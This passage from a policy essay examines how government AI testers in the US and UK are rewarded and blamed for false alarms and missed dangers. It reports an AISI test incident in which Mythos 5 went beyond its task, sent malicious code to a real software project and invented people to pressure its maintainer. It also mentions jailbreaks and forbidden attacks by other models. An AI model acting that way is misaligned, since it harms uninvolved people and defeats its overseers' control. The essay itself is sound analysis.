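Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 26 June to object. Budd accepted that advanced models raised serious security problems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible. His objection is harder to dismiss as partisan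 because he belongs to the president's party. He was worried about American competitiveness, though, and did not suggest that anyone had tampered with a finding.

Withholding a report from the public changes who can blame the assessor, though it does not make the threat look smaller to leaders who can still read the report. If outsiders never see CAISI's results, they are less likely to notice a miss or a false alarm, and the opinion of superiors counts for more. Staff might write more frankly, since a secret report is less likely to produce the headlines that General Abrams feared in Vietnam. But they might also yield to superiors more easily, since nobody outside would know. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the superiors want bad news.

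### Which assessments still appear

CAISI was still publishing in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was released on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, followed six days later. The AP's statement in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad for the whole period since June. It may be right about the autumn, since the centre's home page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news in late November.

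American models appear in these reports only for comparison. CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. So five weeks after the reported pause, the government published a ranking of American models by their ability to attack software. The text of the Kimi K3 study reports that the most capable American models, which it does not name, completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, against 17 for Kimi K3.

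CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten attack-building tasks and answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it privately, so if such results are too dangerous to publish about an American model, they seem at least as dangerous to publish about this one. Officials could reasonably reply that American models are more capable, that developers supplied them in confidence, or that buyers need to hear about the faults of Chinese products. But a government that only wanted American products to look safer would publish much the same reports, so the choice of what to publish doesn't show the motive.

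CAISI was already publishing selectively before June. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but NIST's list of the centre's publications contains only a few reports on particular models. Two are joint tests with the British institute from before the 2025 renaming, and the clearly later ones cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The pause may therefore have changed the public record less than the news coverage suggested, although it removed the prospect of more reports on American models.

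Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds weak safeguards in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers see four failures among Chinese models and none among American ones, and may well conclude that only Chinese models have weak safeguards. They also can't judge how well CAISI assesses American models, because its correct and incorrect findings about them are both secret.

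At least one of the omissions favours Chinese models. Khanna pointed out that the administration's AI plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. Officials who wanted only to make Chinese models look bad would have kept publishing the findings. Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI could not publish its assessments and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

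### Closer to the White House

In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. In November the AP cited two former officials who said the government had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which may be the same arrangement. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

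Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence, which it has lacked, and perhaps more money. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on the government's decision in June to restrict Anthropic's most capable models, although its staff seem to have tested one of them a few days earlier. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* adds that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Congress has considered bills to give CAISI a legal basis. Without that basis, its importance depends largely on who listens to it.

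Both views could be right, as Betts's phrase "Incorruptibility or Influence?" suggests. An official who works near Cairncross will find it easier to get his attention and will also know what he would like to hear. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, that knowledge distorts the subordinate's report. The staff would also know that Cairncross had helped to stop their publications.

It is less obvious what the White House wants to hear. The June order promises not to stifle innovation with regulation, and in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". An alarming report about American models would make both positions harder to defend. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead. Clayton therefore has an AI policy to defend while he oversees the intelligence agencies that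 assess AI.

But senior officials do not all want the same thing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his allies thought Cairncross was responding to advanced AI with too little urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. A frightening assessment might have helped Bessent in that dispute. The quarrel with Anthropic could also make bad news about its models more welcome than bad news about the industry. On balance, the incentives seem to favour reassurance about American AI in general and alarm about particular companies or Chinese rivals, but this is a guess based on the officials' interests, not on any known case of them changing a report.

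### Britain's institute

AISI is also close to its government's leader. Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer regards these ties as a strength, and reports that AISI contributes to the work of regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. But the worry that CAISI's staff will learn what the White House wants applies to Leung too, since she has to give the prime minister both technical findings and policy advice.

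AISI has far more money than CAISI, though sources disagree about how much more, mainly because they count CAISI's funding differently. The AP says CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer adds half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, bringing CAISI's total to $15 million, and says AISI has almost six times as much. That implies a little under $90 million for AISI, so the two sources roughly agree about its budget. The AP's ratio is better for comparing regular income, and Transformer's is better for comparing what each body can spend this year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

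More money and staff should help AISI assess evidence better and make it less dependent on ministers' favour. But they also give it something to lose if ministers stop believing that advanced AI is dangerous. AISI's importance depends on that belief, much as the US Air Force's budget around 1960 depended partly on Soviet missiles, so it has some incentive to inflate threats. CAISI could also gain funding from alarm about AI, but its mission and superiors give it a stronger incentive to play threats down.

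AISI took part in the joint study of Kimi K3, and its findings also appear in the reports that developers issue with new models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that AISI was more productive but does not prove it, because the developers decided what to print and CAISI may have reported its discoveries privately.

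The letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 is a better example of openness, since the prime minister asked AISI to publish an alarming judgment. But Burnham was calling for international action on AI, and the letter supported his case. A stronger test of AISI's independence would be whether it could publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister, such as evidence that a danger he had emphasized was smaller than he had said.

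### What developers can withhold

Both institutes depend on developers to lend them unreleased models. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST had said that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model could do if somebody got past its protections. The public versions would not show this as well. A developer that resented a report could legally offer a less useful version next time, or none.

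This gives testers a reason, not necessarily a selfish one, to soften criticism of the companies they depend on. If CAISI loses access over a blunt report about a minor fault, it may miss a serious danger in the next model. Some tact may therefore be in the public interest, just as an adviser may reasonably save a leader's attention for the threats that matter most. But testers can use the same argument to soften any report, even when the fault is not minor.

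Chinese developers of downloadable models have no such hold over the testers. CAISI copied GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission and does not risk losing access by criticizing the company. Even if no politician interfered, this difference could make reports on American models gentler than reports on Chinese ones.

American developers also need the government's goodwill, which limits their leverage. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the publication pause. A developer that pulled out of testing would arouse suspicion, and the June restrictions on Anthropic showed that the government can seriously harm a company. Companies may also prefer a familiar tester to a new regulator. But a threat can work without being carried out, so its influence is hard to detect.

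The movement of staff between laboratories and government may add to that influence. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A tester who hopes for a well-paid job at a laboratory may avoid offending it, much as Hong and Kubik's stock analysts had reason to favour their brokerages' clients. But laboratories also hire people to find flaws before attackers do, so finding serious flaws could help a tester's career. Former laboratory staff may also know best what to worry about. No one can say which effect is larger without data comparing testers' findings with their later jobs. Banning such moves would remove the temptation, but it would also exclude many of the people able to do the work.

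### Evidence that someone changed a finding

Earlier disputes suggest what evidence of political interference at CAISI might look like. Abrams's cable about enemy numbers in Vietnam and the 2025 request to rewrite the Venezuela memorandum both gave political reasons for wanting a different text. For CAISI, the equivalent would be two drafts with different conclusions and a message asking for the change for reasons unrelated to the tests. Testimony from the people who ran the tests would also help, particularly if they had objected at the time.

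A late edit to a report does not by itself show political interference. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, when CAISI finished the assessment, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day of release. The text was therefore changed after the assessment was complete, apparently just to update a figure. NIST also updated the Kimi K3 study three weeks after publishing it, which could have been a correction, an addition or an improper change.

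AI testing has an advantage over most intelligence work because another team can repeat the test on the same model, though the scores may differ for innocent reasons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests without special instructions from Z.ai, and that CAISI's results on a common programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A gap would be suspicious only if it remained after both teams had used the same version and settings. Joint tests with AISI make this easier to check, because a second government has taken part and would probably notice if CAISI's published figures were wrong.

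Political pressure is more likely to affect the summary than the scores. An official can change "weak" to "mixed" without changing any scores, and the testers may accept the new word as a matter of taste. To detect this, an investigator with access to the unpublished reports could collect models with similar results and compare the words CAISI used for American and Chinese models, or for Anthropic's and its rivals'. If CAISI regularly used milder language for favoured companies' models despite similar scores, and the difference appeared only after the White House became involved, ordinary disagreement about wording would be unlikely to explain it.

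## When an AI risk finding looks like a false alarm or a missed danger

A second team can check an AI test's score by repeating the test, but it is harder to find out whether the danger was real. Testers measure what a model can do under conditions they choose, but the harm it does also depends on who uses it, what safeguards its developer adds and how well the possible victims protect themselves. If a tester reports a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, no attack follows and the finding looks like a false alarm. An intelligence warning looks like one too when it deters an invasion.

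### "Can", "cannot rule out" and "will"

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company was offering only to selected organisations. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

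Evaluators who report that a model can do something are unlikely to be blamed for a false alarm, because the finding remains true even if no criminal ever uses the model. AISI also explained that its test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Testers take a bigger risk when they say that a model cannot do something. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so without that caution AISI would have had a missed danger on its record.

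"We cannot rule out X" is safer still for the tester. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the scientific report of that name, notes that major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Events can hardly prove such a statement wrong, because it raises the possibility of an attack without predicting one. But the leader learns little from it, since it is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in three. A leader who treats it as a warning has in effect set the threshold for acting at zero. Such a statement may still be the honest one to make. AISI had not tried Mythos Preview on a well-defended network, so it wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack one.

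A tester who predicts that a model will cause harm has to be right about how attackers and defenders will act, as well as about the model. If the harm doesn't occur, anyone can see that the prediction was wrong. AISI made no such prediction about Mythos Preview, though whether a model will cause harm is what leaders most want to know.

Readers can also mistake one claim for another. Quinn took AISI's April findings to mean that it was still unclear whether Mythos posed a fundamental threat. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, was much more alarming, though both articles reported both sides of the findings. Critics can later quote the cautious half of the report as a missed danger if a serious attack follows, or the alarming half as a false alarm if none does.

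### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released a somewhat stronger model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. It was also offering the public Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards against misuse. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

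Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the danger in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* traces the claim to security researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

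Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But it said it had admitted at Fable's launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private groups had helped test the safeguards in thousands of hours of attacks. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

The official testers therefore knew a good deal about these models, but they do not seem to have raised the alarm. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was briefed on what the technology could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI has published no assessment of Fable, so outsiders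 cannot tell whether its staff thought the restrictions were justified.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable. Four days later Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted all the restrictions. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that officials had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models and that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The word "now" suggests that the danger had been real and had since fallen, but an official could also use it to retreat without admitting a mistake. Bessent and Wiles had been pressing the department to restore access, so the reversal does not prove that anyone had changed their view of the danger.

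Whether the restrictions were a false alarm depends on what officials were warning about. If they meant only that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards in some way, they were right, but the same was true of every other model. If they meant that Fable would give foreign attackers help they could not get elsewhere, the alarm was false if GPT-5.5 gave the same help. An independent team could test this by giving both models the same software and comparing the flaws each one found. The team would also need to try the jailbreak on more dangerous requests, because a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws might also expose serious ones.

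The absence of a disaster after Fable returned on 1 July does not show whether the danger was real. There would also have been no disaster if the danger had never existed, if Anthropic had fixed it, or if nobody had exploited it yet.

Officials could also have been right to impose the 18-day ban even if the danger turned out not to exist. Suppose the ban did society 1 unit of net harm if the danger was not real and 19 units of net good if it was. Acting would then have been worthwhile at any probability of danger above 5 per cent, provided that officials used the time to find out more. But the harm included some loss of security. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban shut out foreign cyber defenders, and that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. A false alarm of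 this kind could leave the people it was meant to protect more exposed to the attacks that officials feared.

### A scare or new evidence

The restrictions followed a wider change in policy by the Trump administration, which had prioritized rapid development with few controls. In May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, and officials were reportedly considering requiring government clearance for new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change. Trump's order followed on 2 June, though Chatham House reports that lobbying had cut its period of early government access from 90 days to 30.

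This looks like the lowered warning threshold that often follows a miss, although there had been only a scare. But new evidence could also reasonably have worried officials whose threshold had never changed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

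One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether officials treated models alike when the evidence about them was similar. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, and by Anthropic's account it could do whatever had alarmed the government about Fable. Yet it stayed on the market while Fable was unavailable. A lower threshold alone is hard to reconcile with this, since it should have caught both models. The administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic may explain the difference, or it may be that someone had given officials a report about Fable in particular. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request, so by then officials were applying more caution to at least one other company.

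New evidence seems enough to explain the testing agreements, which extended work that CAISI had never stopped doing. The June ban looks more like a reaction to a scare. Officials imposed it suddenly, on narrow evidence, and dropped it within three weeks when powerful people objected. Their reversal resembles accountability ping-pong, in which agencies swing between false alarms and missed dangers.

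Future changes to the threshold will be harder to see because the June order's standard for hacking ability is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. If the NSA lowered the standard after a scare, the public would see only that the scheme covered more models.

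### When the test does the harm

In July one of AISI's own tests put real people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that it set seven models in a simulated network. To test the limits of the models' abilities, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and found that in ten runs a model had gone beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations.

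Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs, out of the 43 in which AISI used it. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It published its account on 4 August, one week later.

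The incident was a finding about the models and also an accident for which AISI was partly to blame. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. It had worded some of the tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to have no permitted solution, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. AISI's job was to judge what these models might do, and it had underestimated them in its own testing, so the incident was also, in a sense, a missed danger.

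AISI had a reason to stress how new and alarming the model's behaviour was, since that made its own mistakes look smaller, while Anthropic had a reason to stress the unusual test conditions. AISI nevertheless said in its report that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments that safely recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. A badly worded task is therefore unlikely to explain the whole episode. However, Järviniemi and colleagues work for AISI, so the outside review that the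 institute planned with METR, an independent evaluator, would be useful.

Unlike blame for a miss or a false alarm, blame for a testing accident gives testers a reason to avoid realistic tests, for instance by leaving the filters on or cutting off the internet completely. Their warning threshold might stay the same, but d-prime would fall, because dangerous and harmless models look more alike in an undemanding test. Testers' caution about accidents could therefore cause more misses.

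AISI's response seems sensible so far. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Staff must now justify giving a model access, and the institute is building finer controls that should keep its tests realistic. AISI has also continued to report risks since the accident. In late September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the same type of forbidden attack, this time in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

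### The National Cyber Security Centre's two messages

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since released fixes at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Anyone judging the warning that week would have had reason to call it a false alarm.

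Six weeks later Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November the centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The June warning now looked much more accurate, though a marked rise may be much less than a transformation.

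The same statement was also reassuring. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as writing that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The two messages are compatible because attacks can increase even when organisations have the means to stop them. Events could have proved the NCSC wrong on either point, though its statement would have been easier to check if it had put a number on the rise.

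The reassurance also shifts some of the blame from the NCSC to victims. If organisations can prevent nearly every attack, the next victim will seem at fault for ignoring the advice, rather than the NCSC for failing to warn. That may be fair, but it is convenient for the NCSC. The reassurance may not last. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models completed AISI's hardest simulation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

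The autumn rise is weak evidence that the June ban on foreign access to Fable was justified. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to ready-made hacking software that attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The ban would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open model. It might have reduced the resale of Anthropic's models, but the NCSC did not identify whose models the resellers offered.

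### Whether AI warnings have cried wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some of the people involved later helped found Anthropic, so sceptics could easily point to GPT-2 when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release.

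The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm if OpenAI meant that this particular model would do great harm. But its claim was closer to "we cannot rule it out", and it wanted time to learn more. Much better models later filled parts of the internet with machine-written text. This does not make the warning about GPT-2 correct, because anyone who gave the same warning about every model would eventually see one of them do harm.

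The evidence about Mythos Preview is stronger but mixed. Epoch AI found a large advance in the model's ability to build attacks from known software flaws, but was less sure about its ability to find new ones. In May, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 average. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for this work, so the extra effort may explain much of the increase. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

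Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too easy to separate the two models. It concluded that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were more than hype. Anthropic therefore seems to have had good grounds for warning about the model's ability to build attacks, but weaker grounds for claiming a similar leap in its ability to find flaws.

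Companies issued both of these warnings, and a company can profit from a reputation for building powerful technology. It would be unfair to judge AISI or CAISI by the companies' record, though the public may not distinguish government testers from companies. A short run of failed warnings is also weak evidence of exaggeration, since most honest warnings of unlikely dangers don't come true.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, responds more broadly to those who want proof before governments act by describing an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* adds that the evidence often arrives only after a technology is in wide use, and cites the report's finding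 that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave afterwards.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, because a warning threshold close to 100 per cent makes sense only if a false alarm is far worse than a miss. But the dilemma doesn't show that any particular warning was justified, and one could cite it to defend both the GPT-2 delay and the Fable ban. OpenAI's delay inconvenienced some researchers for nine months, whereas the ban took away a product that, according to Anthropic, was available to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom were using it to protect their systems. The ban may therefore have needed stronger evidence than the delay did.

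## Ways to change what assessors are punished and rewarded for

Whoever imposes a ban or a delay is responsible for weighing its downsides, but the assessor who supplied the evidence often gets blamed if the measure later looks foolish. Some remedies would judge assessors on more than their latest error, and others would make it harder to punish them for that error.

### Scoring many forecasts

Leaders can grade assessors who state probabilities, usually with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this squares the gap between the stated probability of the event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not), then adds the same calculation for the probability that it would not occur. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. An assessor who gives a 20 per cent chance of invasion scores 0.08 (0.2² + 0.2²) if there is no invasion and 1.28 (0.8² + 0.8²) if there is one.

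The table shows what an assessor who really believes the chance is 20 per cent can expect from three different reports.

| Reported chance | Score if no attack | Score if attack | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.365 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The honest report has the best expected score, so an assessor who cares only about the score has no reason to overstate or understate a threat.

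Tetlock and Mellers proposed such scoring as a way out of accountability ping-pong. Disputes about an estimate usually mix disagreement about the facts with disagreement about which error is worse. If the assessor reports only a probability, a leader who mainly fears a miss and one who mainly fears a false alarm can accept the same figure and act differently, without accusing the assessor of bias. Agencies could also use the scores to test whether their hiring, training and promotion practices improve analysts' accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this research is worth funding even if its chance of success is modest, because it would cost millions and a single intelligence failure can cost billions.

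Both later helped run a large test of what forecasters should answer for, in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned all but a comparison group to one of three conditions. Under outcome accountability, forecasters answered only for their accuracy. Under process accountability, they answered for how they worked, including how often they updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their written reasons. Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to both.

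Many psychologists had expected process accountability to work best, because in laboratory studies people judged on results often became anxious and clung to earlier decisions. In the tournament, it did worst of the three kinds of accountability. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the Brier scores were 0.28 for outcome accountability, 0.30 for hybrid and 0.33 for process, and the gap between outcome and process grew over the ten months. For individual forecasters, that gap was only about 0.02, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately, so they may have been less able from the start.

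Process accountability did produce more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. Leaders need reasons as well as numbers, so a hybrid system looks attractive for an intelligence agency.

Forecasters in the tournament worked under easier conditions than government analysts do. The questions had clear answers within months, and the participants were volunteers whose careers were not at stake. Nobody punished them more for misses than for false alarms, so the results do not show that a good score would protect an analyst from an angry minister.

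### Whether scores work for rare disasters

Scoring works poorly for the dangers that matter most. Suppose an agency assesses 35 unrelated threats, each with a 2 per cent chance of being real. A careful assessor says 2 per cent every time and a complacent one says 0.1 per cent. There is a 49 per cent chance that none of the threats is real and the complacent assessor scores better. Yet if society's threshold for a warning is 1 per cent, the careful assessor was right to warn about all 35. The careful assessor's expected lead would be twice the typical effect of luck only after almost 900 such threats.

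Agencies can partly get around this by scoring predictions about more frequent events. AI testers could predict whether any model will complete a particular simulated attack by a given date, and know within months whether they were right. AISI made a prediction of this kind in November 2025, when it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. That rate soon proved too slow. But a tester who is good at predicting test results may still be bad at predicting what criminals will do. An agency that chooses its own questions can also improve its score by choosing easy ones.

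Reviewers have to judge assessments of rare dangers by their reasoning. They could do this more fairly by picking assessments at random before anyone knows the outcome, and by including reassuring ones that nobody has complained about. Neither hindsight nor outcome bias could then affect the verdict. But people judged on procedure tend to play safe by following standard practice, which may be out of date by the time an unusual threat appears.

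### Agreeing the response in advance

An assessor who honestly reports a 5 per cent chance of attack will usually see no attack. Leaders may forgive the warning more easily if they have already decided what to do at 5 per cent. A government might agree to send an extra reconnaissance flight when the chance of invasion reaches 1 per cent, put regular troops on alert at 5 per cent and call up reservists at 20 per cent. The assessor would report the probability, and the leaders who chose the thresholds would answer for the cost of acting on them. This should greatly reduce the blame an assessor expects for a false alarm.

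The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, people made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost. The 1976 swine flu campaign might have gone better if officials had agreed, when they ordered the vaccine, how far the virus had to spread before they used it. But nobody seems to have compared governments that set thresholds in advance with those that do not.

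Fixed thresholds also give people a new reason to distort estimates. If the threshold for an alert is 5 per cent, an assessor who puts the chance at 4 but favours an alert can write 5. A minister who opposes the alert has a reason to press for 4, because the estimate now determines whether an alert is issued. Leaders could reduce this pressure by treating the thresholds as defaults that they may overrule with a written explanation, or by averaging several independent estimates. Some leaders may also refuse to name any threshold above zero.

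President Trump's June 2026 order sets part of a response in advance by tying early government access to models to a classified measure of their hacking ability. Because the NSA's director both sets and applies that measure, the Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that work for the Defense Department to assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, but they do depend on the Pentagon and might be reluctant to contradict it.

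The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) comes close to the formula for the warning threshold. It covers risks such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. That is a sensible comparison, but the draft would leave licensed private auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions meet that standard. In effect, the auditors would decide how many deaths a model's benefits are worth, a choice that elected leaders ought to make.

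### Dissent and agreed tests

Recorded dissent mainly reduces the incentive to herd. In the reputation model, Ben copied Ana's prediction and hid evidence that pointed to war. If he had to write down his own reading before hearing hers, their superiors would have both readings.

American intelligence estimates have long included dissents, with mixed results. The Energy Department's experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, but their objection did not change the main judgment. Air Force intelligence dissented about Soviet missiles in 1961 and was wrong. A dissent is easy to write, so an agency can also use one as insurance against later blame. Dissenters who had to give a probability would have something to lose, because objecting to everything would lower their scores.

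Tetlock and Mellers also propose adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree choose a test together and say beforehand what result would change their minds. They note that partisans accept a welcome claim if they can believe it, but accept an unwelcome one only if they must. Agreeing on the test first makes it harder to switch standards once the result is known.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate was 20 per cent among the worried participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, and neither group had moved much towards the other. They did identify questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their views. One of the most informative was whether independent evaluators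 would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. Adversarial collaboration may therefore be better at showing what people disagree about than at ending the disagreement, though knowing this would still help a leader choose between two advisers.

### Protected reports of error

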